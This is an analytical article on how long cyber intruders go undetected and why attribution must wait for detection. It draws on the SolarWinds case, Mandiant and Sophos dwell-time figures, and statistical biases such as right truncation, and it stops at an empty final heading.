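# How long intruders stay undetected, and why no one can be blamed for a theft before it is found

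## What dwell time is and why attribution has to wait for it

Dwell time is the number of days from an intruder's first access to a computer network to the detection of the intrusion. Most published figures come from incident responders, the firms or teams that victims call in to investigate and end intrusions. Mandiant, a responder owned by Google, reports a median of 14 days for all intrusions in its 2025 casework and 122 days for espionage (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

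Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. It may be a security firm's private conclusion or a government's public accusation, and a victim generally needs one or the other before it can prosecute, sanction or retaliate against anyone. Attribution cannot begin until someone notices the intrusion, so the earliest it can start is when dwell time ends.

How long detection takes depends heavily on what the intruder wants. Spies collect information secretly, usually for a state, and benefit from every extra day they go undetected. Ransomware attackers encrypt or steal data and demand payment, so they eventually have to tell the victim about the attack.

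### One intrusion, from first access to accusation

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. The intrusion there has an unusually full public record. Much of it is in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

The intruder first got into SolarWinds' systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO, which relies on the company's chief executive, but no one has published the exact day. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, posted in January 2021, started the timeline with the earliest suspicious activity the forensic teams had found by then, from September 2019. Four months later, SolarWinds had evidence that an intruder had been in its systems for at least nine months before October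 2019, but it still could not establish precisely when or how the intruder got in. Investigators often have to estimate when a dwell time began, and they can do so only after someone discovers the intrusion.

After first access, an intruder spreads from the first foothold to other machines and accounts. At SolarWinds the intruder compromised credentials, watched the software development environment and the company's email, and in October 2019 tested whether code could be inserted into Orion while the company's machines were building it. From February 2020 the intruder inserted a working backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access, which investigators later called SUNBURST. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped it to customers in updates between late March and early June. The backdoor lay dormant on a customer's server for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system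 and connected to the intruder's servers. The intruder then decided which victims to pursue. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, and SolarWinds estimates that the intruder used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them.

SolarWinds found that the intruder had created and moved files that probably contained source code, but it could not determine what was actually in them. The intruder had also moved files to a jump server, a machine that connects separate parts of a network. The company took this to be preparation for exfiltration, which is copying data out of the victim's network.

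Detection is the moment someone first recognises evidence of the intrusion, which can be later than when they first have that evidence. Before the discovery, a customer reported suspicious activity to SolarWinds, which now thinks the backdoor may have caused it. SolarWinds investigated with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. FireEye, a security firm, detected the campaign in November 2020 when it realised that someone had breached its own systems, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. The next day, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive to government agencies, and the affair was public.

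An investigation begins only after the intrusion is detected. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work into three levels: how the intruder got in, what the operation as a whole looked like, and who ordered it and why. Certainty tends to fall from the first level to the third. Log files and recovered code may establish how the break-in worked, but a judgement about the sponsor usually needs other evidence. In Moonlight Maze, a campaign against US government networks that came to light in 1998, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and searched old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Few private victims can do that. SolarWinds, for example, said in January 2021 that its own inquiries had not independently verified the perpetrators' identity.

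The last stage is the decision to name a culprit. On January 5, 2021, the US government called the intrusion "likely of Russian origin". The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) repeats that phrase and updates it. On April 15 the government formally named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and expressed "high confidence" in the judgement. A government may withhold a conclusion for some time because publishing it can expose the sources and methods behind it.

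If January 2019 is right, the intruder went undetected for about 22 months. The formal accusation took about five more.

### Three clocks that start together

People often use "dwell time" loosely for any of three intervals. All three begin at first access, and they end at different events.

| Interval | Ends when | In the SolarWinds case |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | someone detects the intrusion | about 22 months, to November 2020 |
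| Time the intruder is active | the intruder last has access | no firm end date |
| Time until the public is told | someone discloses the intrusion | about 23 months, to December 13, 2020 |

Common definitions of dwell time conflate it with active time. Reed (2023), in an article for IBM, describes median dwell time as the median number of days an attacker is "present" before detection. That fits an intruder who is still inside when detected, but it fits poorly when the thief has already left, because the victim still doesn't know about the theft and can't begin to attribute it.

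In an invented example, an intruder enters a company's network on March 1, copies a database on March 4 and leaves the same day. On September 1 an administrator reading old firewall records notices the transfer, and on October 1 the company tells its customers. The intruder was active for 3 days, but the dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 184 days, and customers learned of the theft 214 days after the intruder entered.

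Active time can also run past detection. The SolarWinds intruder removed the SUNBURST code from the company's build environment in June 2020, five months before anyone noticed it, but this doesn't prove that the intruder had left. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) complained in a statement that the government was still working to expel the attackers from agency networks six months after the discovery. GAO warned that the intruder might still have had access that nobody had found.

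Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, used records from the attorneys general of eight US states and found that reporting delays were lengthening. They measured the delay from the breach to the official notification, so it includes both the dwell time and the time the victim took to report the breach after discovering it. A longer delay could come from either part. A legal deadline doesn't necessarily shorten the dwell time, since it may start only at discovery, as in Maine, which allows 30 days from then for a report to its attorney general.

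### The wait as a sum

For an intrusion that ends in a public accusation, the stages add up:

time to attribution = dwell time + investigation + decision to name

In an invented example, an intrusion goes unnoticed for 200 days, the investigation takes 60, and the government takes another 40 to decide to speak, so attribution comes on day 300. Halving the investigation time would bring it forward to day 270, while halving the dwell time would bring it forward to day 200.

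This sum has two weaknesses. First, outsiders can rarely tell when investigation ended and deliberation began. In the SolarWinds case, the two together took roughly five months, and the public record does not show how long each lasted. Second, the parts affect one another. A long dwell time can lengthen the investigation, because evidence may disappear before anyone looks for it, so cutting the dwell time may shorten the total by more than the days cut.

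If nobody ever detects an intrusion, its dwell time has no end, so its time to attribution can't be calculated. An average "time to attribution" therefore covers only the intrusions that somebody detected and attributed. To account for the rest, an analysis must also consider how likely an intrusion is to be attributed at all.

### The chance as a product

The probability that someone attributes an intrusion splits into two cases, one in which somebody detects it and one in which nobody does:

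P(attribution) = P(detection) × P(attribution if detected) + P(no detection) × P(attribution if not detected)

Nobody can judge who carried out an intrusion without knowing of it, so the last probability is zero and the second half drops out:

P(attribution) = P(detection) × P(attribution if detected)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states carry out 100 intrusions, that somebody detects 40 of them within five years, and that investigators identify the culprit in 30 of those 40. The chance of attribution is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Flawless investigators would raise it only to 0.40, because they can't attribute an intrusion nobody has detected. If the chance of detection doubled and investigators still identified the culprit in 75% of detected intrusions, the chance of attribution would be 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

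That last figure is probably too optimistic. The extra 40 intrusions are the ones that were harder to find, and an intruder careful enough to avoid notice is likely to have left fewer clues to their identity. Rid and Buchanan make the related point that attribution takes longer and gets harder as the adversary becomes more sophisticated. If so, the 0.75 would fall as the 0.40 rose.

The product also treats attribution as all or nothing, whereas Rid and Buchanan insist that it comes in degrees. "Likely of Russian origin" and "high confidence" that the SVR was responsible are two points on one scale. Anyone who estimates the chance of attribution first has to choose a standard for what counts as attribution and a period to measure over, since an intrusion still hidden after one year may be discovered in the fifth.

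Rid and Buchanan argue, against a common view of the time, that attribution has been succeeding for years and that attackers reliably make mistakes. Their case is persuasive, and the SolarWinds accusation fits it. But almost all their examples come from reports that security companies published about intrusions they had found, so the examples are evidence about the chance of attribution after detection and can't be used to estimate how many intrusions never reached an investigator.

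### Who has to notice

Somebody must detect an intrusion before it can be attributed, but it need not be the victim. SolarWinds learned of its breach from another company that the same intruder had attacked. Responders call this external notification, when the victim hears of the intrusion from an outsider such as the police, a supplier or a security firm. In adversary notification, the victim hears from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. Victims first heard from outsiders in 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases and from attackers in 14%.

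The evidence can also be non-technical. Attribution usually starts from traces on a computer, Rid and Buchanan write, but the "first knowers" of an incident are sometimes intelligence officers or analysts above the technical level, who may suspect malicious activity before there is any technical sign of it, or even before it begins. Detection still comes before attribution in these cases. A spy agency reading the attacker's messages might know who is responsible before it knows which network is the target, but it cannot attribute a particular intrusion until it learns that there is one, by which point it has detected the intrusion. The dwell time may then be close to zero, and the investigation may be nearly complete at the moment of detection.

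Detection makes attribution possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the agency stays silent to protect its source, the victim remains unaware of the theft and the public has nobody to blame, even though a classified file contains an attribution. Even when victims do find out, Rid and Buchanan note that a company or agency may ignore an intrusion that caused no obvious damage, or may improve its defences without paying to learn where the attack came from.

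### What the delay does to deterrence

The prospect of a penalty can deter a state from stealing secrets, but as Rid and Buchanan point out, almost any penalty requires the victim's government to identify the offender first. A penalty therefore usually has to wait for attribution and is no more likely than attribution. The measures in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), which responded to election interference and other conduct as well as SolarWinds, included sanctions on six Russian technology companies and the expulsion of ten diplomatic personnel. They came about 27 months after the probable first access, under an administration that had not been in office when the intrusion began, and by then the SVR had long had whatever it took. If the chance of being identified is 0.30, the invented figure used above, a would-be thief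 can discount the penalty by 70% even if every identified culprit is punished, and one who expects never to be noticed can disregard it. A government can choose whether to punish an intrusion only after someone has found it, and it may still decide against doing so. At the April briefing, a reporter asked why SolarWinds deserved such a response when the United States and its allies engage in cyber espionage too, and a government that finds that question awkward may decide to punish nobody.

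## What incident responders measure, and the figures to date

Responders can usually date the detection of an intrusion easily, because somebody remembers when the alarm went off, the police called or the ransom note appeared. The date of first access is harder to establish, and responders have to work it out from whatever traces survive.

### How a responder dates the first access

Incident responders work backwards from the evidence that prompted the call. Servers, firewalls and remote-access gateways keep logs, which are dated records of connections, log-ons and running programs. If an alarm points to one server, the responder searches its logs for the account and machine the intruder used to reach it, then searches that machine's logs in the same way, and continues until there are no more traces to follow. Operating systems also record when each file was created and last changed, so responders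 can usually date a malicious program's arrival. Dwell time starts on the date of the oldest trace that the responder can tie to the intruder.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), like Reed, defines dwell time by how long the attacker is present. When it discusses the longest cases, however, it counts from "the first evidence of malicious activity", which is closer to what a responder can observe.

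In a hypothetical case, a company calls a responder on June 10, after an alarm that morning. The remote-access logs go back 90 days, and the intruder first logs on in them on April 2. A hidden program on a file server has a creation date of March 20, and other records from that day match that date. The responder sets first access at March 20 and the dwell time at 82 days. If the intruder broke in during January, through a firewall that overwrites its log every week, the true dwell time is at least 48 days longer, and the responder has no way of knowing.

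Missing logs can only make an intrusion appear to start later than it did, which makes the dwell time look shorter. Falsified file dates can make it look shorter or longer. Mandiant has seen skilled intruders falsify dates and wipe logs.

Many intruders log in to a working account with a stolen password, which may have been taken long before, on a machine outside the victim's network. Dwell time still starts at the first log-on, because the intruder had no access to the network before then. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' yearly review of its cases, reports that investigators traced 42% of intrusions to compromised credentials without learning how the attacker got them.

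Some break-ins also involve two groups, one that gets in and another that takes over the access. Mandiant found that the median time for that hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. So in a typical case, the responder gets the same number of days counting from either group's arrival.

### Why responders report the median

The median is the middle value when all the cases are listed in order of length. If five intrusions lasted 2, 5, 14, 40 and 900 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 192, although no case lasted close to 192 days. If the longest had lasted 90 days instead of 900, the mean would drop to about 30 and the median would still be 14.

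Real dwell times have this lopsided shape. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, studied breach notices filed in California and found that the median time from breach to identification was 20 days, while the mean was 101.8. The longest case, at Dominion National, lasted 3,140 days and affected 2.9 million patients. Xu and Nguyen conclude that the mean is unreliable for data like these.

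The median also has a drawback, because it does not reflect how long the longest cases last. If the longest tenth of Mandiant's cases doubled in length, the published median would stay the same. Those cases matter more than the typical ones to anyone interested in theft by states.

### Mandiant's series since 2011

Mandiant published its first *M-Trends* in 2010, and its current table of medians starts with 2011. The figures in the right-hand column are sums of the bands in Mandiant's distribution of dwell times, which goes back to 2018.

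| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Share of cases hidden for more than six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – |
| 2015 | 146 | – |
| 2016 | 99 | – |
| 2017 | 101 | – |
| 2018 | 78 | 32% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30% |
| 2020 | 24 | 21% |
| 2021 | 21 | 19% |
| 2022 | 16 | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 | 12% |
| 2024 | 11 | 13% |
| 2025 | 14 | 12% |

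Part of the fall in median dwell time from 416 days to 10 probably reflects a change in crime. Ransomware attackers end the dwell time by announcing the attack, and Mandiant (2025) names such announcements as an influence on the overall median. But defenders seem to have improved too. Among intrusions that victims discovered themselves, the median fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. Long intrusions also became rarer in Mandiant's casework until 2023, but their share has barely changed since then.

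Mandiant described the rise in median dwell time from 10 to 11 days in 2024 as the first since the series began, but the median had also risen from 99 to 101 days in 2017. The rise to 14 days in 2025 came from intrusions discovered after a week but within six months, whose share grew from 41.5% to 46.8%, while the share discovered within a week fell from 45.1% to 41.5%.

Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. If so, the median could rise even if no kind of intruder stayed longer. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement that accompanied the report, says instead that the rise "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But ransomware cases also took longer to find, with 48.1% discovered within a week, down from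 56.5% the year before. Unless that difference is chance, a larger share of espionage and North Korean cases can't be the whole explanation.

Whether a change in the median could be due to chance depends on the number of cases, and a long-standing objection to the series is that Mandiant doesn't publish that number. For 2025, Mandiant reports more than 500,000 hours of work and gives results as percentages, but it still doesn't say how many cases the medians are based on.

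Mandiant's percentages are consistent with a total of 412 cases. Mandiant divides its cases among 17 industry categories, and with that total every share corresponds to a whole number of victims: 70 high-tech victims are 17.0%, 60 financial victims are 14.6%, and a single victim is 0.2%. The distribution of dwell times fits the same total, with 171 intrusions discovered within a week and one that lasted five years or more. The ransomware figures also fit, and imply 54 cases. A multiple of 412 would fit equally well, and Mandiant has confirmed neither.

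If the figure of 412 cases is right, the rise from 11 to 14 days is weak evidence of a real change. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error around the median runs from about the 186th case to the 226th in order of length, or very roughly from 10 days to 21, which includes the previous year's 11. The drop in quickly discovered ransomware cases amounts to four or five cases out of 54. Mandiant's clients also aren't a random sample of victims, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. The fall since 2011 is far too large to be due to chance.

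One of Mandiant's comparisons may also reflect a change in counting. Mandiant reports that the median for victims who learned of the intrusion from outside rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025. But *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave separate figures for 2024 of 26 days when an outside organisation warned the victim and 5 days when the attacker did. The 11-day figure probably combines the two. Mandiant's 2025 chart shows 26 days for outside organisations alone, the same as the year before.

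### The two medians of 122 days

Mandiant found that spies who were eventually caught had gone unnoticed for a median of 122 days, almost nine times its median for all cases. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, an espionage backdoor, the average was 393 days.

Mandiant reports the same median, 122 days, for a separate group of cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities and earn money for the North Korean government. The employer gives them their initial access to the network and a plausible reason to be on it every day. In several cases, more than a year passed before anyone found out. Mandiant classes this as employment fraud for financial gain, so the figure is not a second measurement of how long spies stay hidden.

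Mandiant encountered 288 threat clusters in its 2025 investigations. A threat cluster is a set of activity that analysts believe to be the work of one actor, whether or not they can name that actor. Espionage groups made up 16% of the clusters (about 46), up from 8% in 2024. The share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% over the same period.

These percentages count groups, and one group can break into many organisations or only one, so the number of espionage cases didn't necessarily double when the share of espionage groups did. Mandiant also doesn't say how many cases the 122-day median is based on. There may be only a few dozen, in which case the margin of error is much wider than for the overall median.

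The espionage median also depends on a judgement about motive, which is itself a step towards attribution. Mandiant could not determine the goal of 37% of the clusters it encountered. Some of those may have been spies who left too little evidence to classify, in which case the espionage median omits their dwell times. None of Mandiant's figures include spies nobody has discovered.

### Why Sophos reports three days

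Sophos examined 661 cases that its teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025 and found a median dwell time of 3 days. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, and just over half of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer. Manufacturers were the largest group, at about a fifth.

The 3-day figure combines cases from two Sophos services. About 69% came from customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems constantly, and their median was 2 days. The other 31% came from incident response, where Sophos investigates after a victim calls for help, and their median was 5 days. Without the monitored customers, the headline figure for that year would have been 5 days.

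Mandiant's figure of 14 days and Sophos' figure of 3 days can both be right, because each describes one company's cases. Sophos mostly handles criminal attacks on small firms, many of which have someone monitoring alerts. Mandiant's cases include many state spies and people who got jobs under false identities, and these intruders try to stay for months. Neither company claims that its cases are a sample of all victims.

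The mix of attackers doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Mandiant's ransomware cases also ran longer than Sophos'. Mandiant's had a median of 9 days. Sophos' incident-response cases had a median of 5 days overall and 6 without ransomware, so the median for ransomware can't have been more than 5. Mandiant's clients may have larger networks or keep older logs, which let a responder trace an intrusion further back, or they may call Mandiant only when a case is difficult. The published figures can't be used to test any of these explanations.

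Changes in what a responder sells can also alter its statistics. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempts to hijack business email accounts, and suspects the cause was a new service that let customers hire its responders by the hour, which made small investigations affordable. It also excluded cases whose details its staff could not clarify. If long intrusions are more likely to have unclear timelines, excluding those cases would shorten the median, though Sophos doesn't say how many it excluded.

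A short dwell time doesn't always mean the defender did well. Sophos credits its low median partly to faster detection and partly to faster attackers. An attacker who finishes in two days and then demands money produces a dwell time of two days. In Sophos' cases, data typically left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. Prompt discovery usually didn't identify the culprit, at least where theft was the whole crime. Sophos could not attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group, and its investigators often see thieves enter quietly, copy what they want and leave without making contact.

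### Figures from outside the responders' files

California requires businesses and state agencies to notify residents when someone breaches their unencrypted personal information, and the state's attorney general publishes the notices. Xu and Nguyen collected all 2,123 notices from January 2012 to the end of 2020. Because the law requires breached organizations to report, the data don't depend on who hired which responder, but the organizations supply the dates themselves, and 37% of the notices lack the date of the breach, the date it was identified, or both.

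Where both dates exist, organisations identified half of the breaches within 20 days but took more than 96 days to identify a quarter of them. The yearly medians show no clear trend, with 0 days in 2012, 37.5 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. Over the same period, Mandiant's median fell from 243 days to 24. That decline may therefore be specific to the kind of intrusion Mandiant investigates. The two sets also differ in content, because the notices include accidents. In one notice, a university health system had made files from an HIV study accessible to everyone working at a partner charity.

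Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, used the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of disclosed breaches in a standard format, which then held 5,856 reports. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software, only 150 gave an exact time to discovery. The average was 198 days, with a range from 10 hours to 6 years. About a third of the victims discovered the breach within 60 days and 72% within 198 days, so the median must be between 60 and 198 days.

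Those 150 entries are weak support for any general claim. They make up 8% of the relevant incidents, and breaches with well-documented timelines are probably large or notorious. The database dates the six-year case to October 2014, which Farhang and Grossklags think is more likely the month of discovery than the month of entry. They consider the timing data insufficient for robust conclusions. Their figure is mainly useful as a historical record of a period when Mandiant's median was also well over 100 days in most years.

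Verizon's annual breach report has a much larger sample, but the timing chart in its 2016 edition doesn't measure dwell time. That edition drew on more than 100,000 incidents, of which 3,141 were confirmed breaches, and the VERIS database was one of its sources. The chart, which Farhang and Grossklags examined, covers two intervals: from the start of an attack to the first compromise, and from that compromise to the first theft of data. Both can end long before anyone detects the intruder.

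IBM's yearly study of what breaches cost reports the mean time to identify a breach. Xu and Nguyen quote IBM's figures as 206 days for 2019, 207 for 2020 and 212 for 2021. Mandiant's median for 2021 was 21 days, about a tenth of IBM's figure. Much of that gap could come from comparing a mean with a median, since the mean was five times the median for the same breaches in the California notices. The rest presumably comes from differences in the organisations and incidents that the two companies count.

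## Why the published figures understate how long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, Sophos and California's attorney general can count only the intrusions that somebody has discovered. When each of them finishes its count for the year, other intrusions are still going on unnoticed, and a long intrusion is more likely than a short one to be among them. The published medians also depend on how many ransomware cases a responder takes on and how far back its clients' records go, so they can fall even if spies stay in networks as long as before.

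### Intrusions that outlast the count

A dataset that includes only cases that ended before a cut-off date misses many of the longest ones. Statisticians call this right truncation. *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) gives the example of an autopsy study, which cannot include anyone who is still alive. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing right truncation with right censoring, where researchers know a case has begun but not when it will end. For example, a hospital can record a stay of at least 12 days for a patient who is still in bed. A responder can't make the same kind of entry for a hidden intrusion, because it doesn't know the intrusion exists.

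Suppose 1,000 intrusions begin at a steady rate over 730 days, with true dwell times that average 400 days. Suppose also that the daily detection chance, the probability that somebody detects a still-hidden intrusion within the next day, is always about 1 in 400. Dwell times then follow an exponential distribution, in which short intrusions are common and very long ones are rare. On day 730, a researcher collects every intrusion detected so far.

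An intrusion that began on day 30 has had 700 days to be discovered, and there is an 83% chance that somebody has found it. One that began on day 630 has had only 100 days, so the chance is 22%, and it can enter the dataset only if its dwell time is 100 days or less.

In general, somebody finds an intrusion within u days with probability 1 − e^(−u/m), where m is the mean dwell time and e is about 2.718. Because intrusions start at a steady rate, the time left before the cut-off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L, the length of the study. Averaging the probability over all those values gives the share found:

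share found = 1 − (m/L) × (1 − e^(−L/m))

With m = 400 and L = 730, e^(−L/m) is 0.161, so the share found is 1 − 0.548 × 0.839, or 54.0%. The same kind of averaging gives the mean dwell time of the intrusions in the dataset:

mean of those found = [m(1 + e^(−L/m)) − (2m²/L)(1 − e^(−L/m))] ÷ share found

That comes to (464.5 − 367.7) ÷ 0.540, or about 179 days.

The researcher therefore has 540 cases with an average of 179 days, less than half the true average of 400. The median is also too low, at 141 days instead of 277. The researcher has measured all 540 cases correctly, but the other 460 intrusions are still hidden, and they will average about 660 days if somebody eventually finds them all.

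Mandiant sorts its cases by the year of the investigation, not the year the intrusion began, so this example doesn't justify doubling its medians. Charniga and colleagues explain that data sorted by end date avoid right truncation but have a related bias, which depends on whether cases are becoming more or less common. If attackers had started intrusions at the same rate for decades, and every one was eventually found, the intrusions found in a single year would average the full 400 days. If the number of new intrusions doubled every year, recent ones would make up more of those found, and the average would be 227 days. If the number fell by a fifth every year, the average would be about 529 days.

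Mandiant's espionage figures would therefore be too low if spies have been breaking into more networks each year. That is plausible, but a count of discoveries can't confirm it. The 179-day result applies more directly to short histories. If a hacking group began work two years ago, a study of it can't include a dwell time of three years, however well the group hides.

### More ransomware, lower median

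Each extra ransomware case usually adds a short dwell time to a responder's list. Suppose a responder handles five espionage cases every year, always with dwell times of 60, 90, 120, 200 and 400 days. It also handles a growing number of ransomware cases, half with a dwell time of 4 days and half with 6.

| Year | Ransomware cases | Espionage cases | Espionage median (days) | Overall median (days) |
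|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 | 90 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 120 | 6 |

The overall median falls from 90 days to 6, even though the responder finds spies no faster. Most of the fall comes in the third year, when ransomware cases become more than half of the caseload, so the median case is now a ransomware case.

Mandiant's 2020 figures show a similar effect. SecurityWeek reported a median of 24 days for all cases, 5 for ransomware and 45 for everything else. The overall median had been 56 days the year before. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* reported that ransomware had grown from 14% of Mandiant's investigations to 25%. Mandiant's own report said that the ransomware cases "undoubtedly drove down the median dwell time", as quoted in Vumetric's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021).

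Ransomware can't explain the whole fall, though. Without the short ransomware cases, the 2019 median would presumably have been above 56 days, and the 2020 median for non-ransomware cases was 45. Vumetric also reports that 78% of ransomware cases lasted 30 days or less, which allows a rough calculation. If ransomware had stayed at 14% of the caseload in 2020 and nothing else had changed, the overall median would have been between 30 and 35 days. On that estimate, ransomware's growing share accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the 32-day fall.

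The overall median can also understate progress. It fell by an eighth in 2021, from 24 days to 21. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reported that the median for cases without ransomware fell by a fifth, from 45 days to 36. The ransomware median stayed at 5 days. Even the 36-day median covers ordinary thieves and fraudsters as well as spies.

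### Start dates that are too late

Missing logs can greatly shorten the measured dwell time, because they make an intrusion appear to start later than it did. In the 730-day example, suppose that no trace lasts longer than 90 days. Nearly two thirds of the 540 discovered intrusions went on for longer than that, and the responder would record each of them as 90 days. The measured average would drop from 179 days to 73, while the true mean is 400.

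That is a worst case, because file dates and other traces often outlive the logs. Mandiant presumably used such traces to arrive at an average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM intrusions, even though companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. But Mandiant warns that with logs that short, victims can't identify how the intruder got in, and without knowing that, responders can't be sure of the date either.

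Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, note that a cartel's official start is either the earliest date supported by evidence or a date the defendants negotiated with the authorities. The true start is unlikely to be later than the official one and may be much earlier, so the recorded durations are probably too short.

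### When better detection raises the median

Suppose responders find nine ordinary intrusions in a year, lasting 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 days, so that the median and mean are both 10 days. Then a security firm publishes a scanner for a previously undetectable backdoor, and it finds four espionage intrusions that began 300, 500, 700 and 900 days earlier. Across all 13 cases, the median is 14 days and the mean is 192. Without the scanner, the four espionage intrusions would have remained undetected and the median would have stayed at 10 days.

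Anyone who read only the medians would conclude that detection had got worse. The median should come back down in later years, once defenders have cleared the backlog and the scanner catches new intrusions early.

Better detection may have contributed to the 2025 rise in Mandiant's median. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long espionage and North Korean cases. It would see more of these cases if such intruders broke in more often, but also if its clients became better at noticing them. Victims discovered 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before. That is consistent with better detection, but a change in which victims hired Mandiant could equally explain it.

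### Why the records can't show how many intrusions stay hidden

Correcting for late start dates and changing caseloads would improve the dwell-time estimates for known intrusions, but it wouldn't show how many intrusions are never found.

Harrington and Wei proved the equivalent point for cartels, and their argument applies to intrusions with small changes. Suppose that in any month an intrusion can end either because somebody detects it or because the intruder leaves and removes all the evidence, so that nobody can ever find it. The table compares two invented populations in which the chances of these outcomes are reversed.

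| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 900 |
| Chance of detection each month | 9% | 1% |
| Chance each month that the intruder leaves undetected | 1% | 9% |
| Intrusions detected | 90 | 90 |
| Average dwell time of those detected | 10 months | 10 months |
| Intrusions never detected | 10 | 810 |

In both populations, 9 intrusions are detected in their first month, about 8 in their second, about 7 in their third, and so on. A responder who handled every detected case would have the same 90 files, with the same dates, from either population. Yet 10% of the intrusions in population A are never detected, compared with 90% in population B.

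If a fraction q of ongoing intrusions are discovered each month, and a fraction d end each month for any reason, the share that nobody ever finds is 1 − q/d. Researchers can estimate d from the records, because the number of recorded cases falls by that fraction with each extra month of dwell time. They can't estimate q, which could be anything from just above zero up to d, so the share never found could be anywhere from zero to nearly 1.

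Harrington and Wei found that other economists had overlooked this. Several studies of discovered cartels estimated that a cartel has about a 15% chance of ending in any year, and many later writers treated that as the chance that the authorities catch it. A brief to a US appeals court cited such estimates to support the claim that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington says he made the same mistake in earlier work.

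Their model also gives the best reason not to assume that the published figures are always too low. If every cartel faces the same chances of collapse and discovery, and cartels have formed at a steady rate for a long time, the discovered ones have the same average lifespan as the rest. Bias appears when cartels differ. If some are easier to catch than others, they are overrepresented among the discovered cartels and are caught early, so the average comes out too low. The average comes out too high when some cartels are more likely to collapse by themselves, because many short-lived ones disappear before anyone notices them. In Harrington and Wei's simulations the error was usually below 20%, although in one extreme case the average for discovered cartels was about 34% too high.

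Intruders seem to differ a great deal in how easy they are to catch, which supports the view that the figures are too low. But many thieves come and go within days without anyone noticing. Leaving them out overstates the average time that intruders are active. It does not overstate the average dwell time, because dwell time keeps running after an unnoticed thief has left.

### What an estimate of the hidden share must assume

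Estimating the number of hidden intrusions requires an assumption that can't come from the records, such as the shape of the distribution of dwell times. In *Truncating the Exponential with a Uniform Distribution*, Weißbach and Wied (2020) showed how to estimate the true mean and the number of missing cases when durations are exponentially distributed and start dates are evenly spread. They applied the method to the lifetimes of German companies, marriages in Rostock and the onset of dementia.

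The same reasoning works on the 730-day example. An analyst who has the 540 cases, and who knows that dwell times are exponential and start dates evenly spread, can calculate that an observed mean of 179 days implies a true mean of 400 days. With that mean, the 540 cases found during the study are 54% of all intrusions, so the analyst divides 540 by 0.54 and gets the correct total of 1,000. But if spies who left no traces had carried out another 1,000 intrusions, the analyst would have the same 540 records and still estimate 1,000, when the true total was 2,000. The method works only if every intrusion can eventually be detected, which is in doubt for the most careful spies.

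Another option is to compare two lists of discoveries. Suppose a security firm knows of 60 espionage intrusions in some industry, a government agency knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The firm found 12 of the agency's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all intrusions, there were 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200 in total. The two lists together cover 88 of them, so 112 would still be hidden. Biologists count animals this way, and human rights researchers use the same method to estimate deaths in war.

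The calculation assumes that an intrusion on the agency's list is no more likely than any other to be on the firm's, which is hard to believe. A clumsy spy is more likely to end up on both lists and a careful one on neither, and agencies pass tips to firms. Both tendencies increase the overlap and make the estimate of the total too low. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for this kind of estimate, uses a weaker assumption, that the lists are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as the victim's industry. That helps if those characteristics capture what makes an intrusion hard to find, but they probably don't include the spy's skill at hiding.

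More data won't settle the matter. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) that two models can fit the overlap between lists equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount. They conclude that researchers who can't justify their assumption from what they know about the data should publish no estimate at all. That is probably the right advice for espionage intrusions at present. Responders also rarely name their clients, so outsiders can't tell which cases appear on two firms' lists.

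### Evidence from secret flaws and old intrusions

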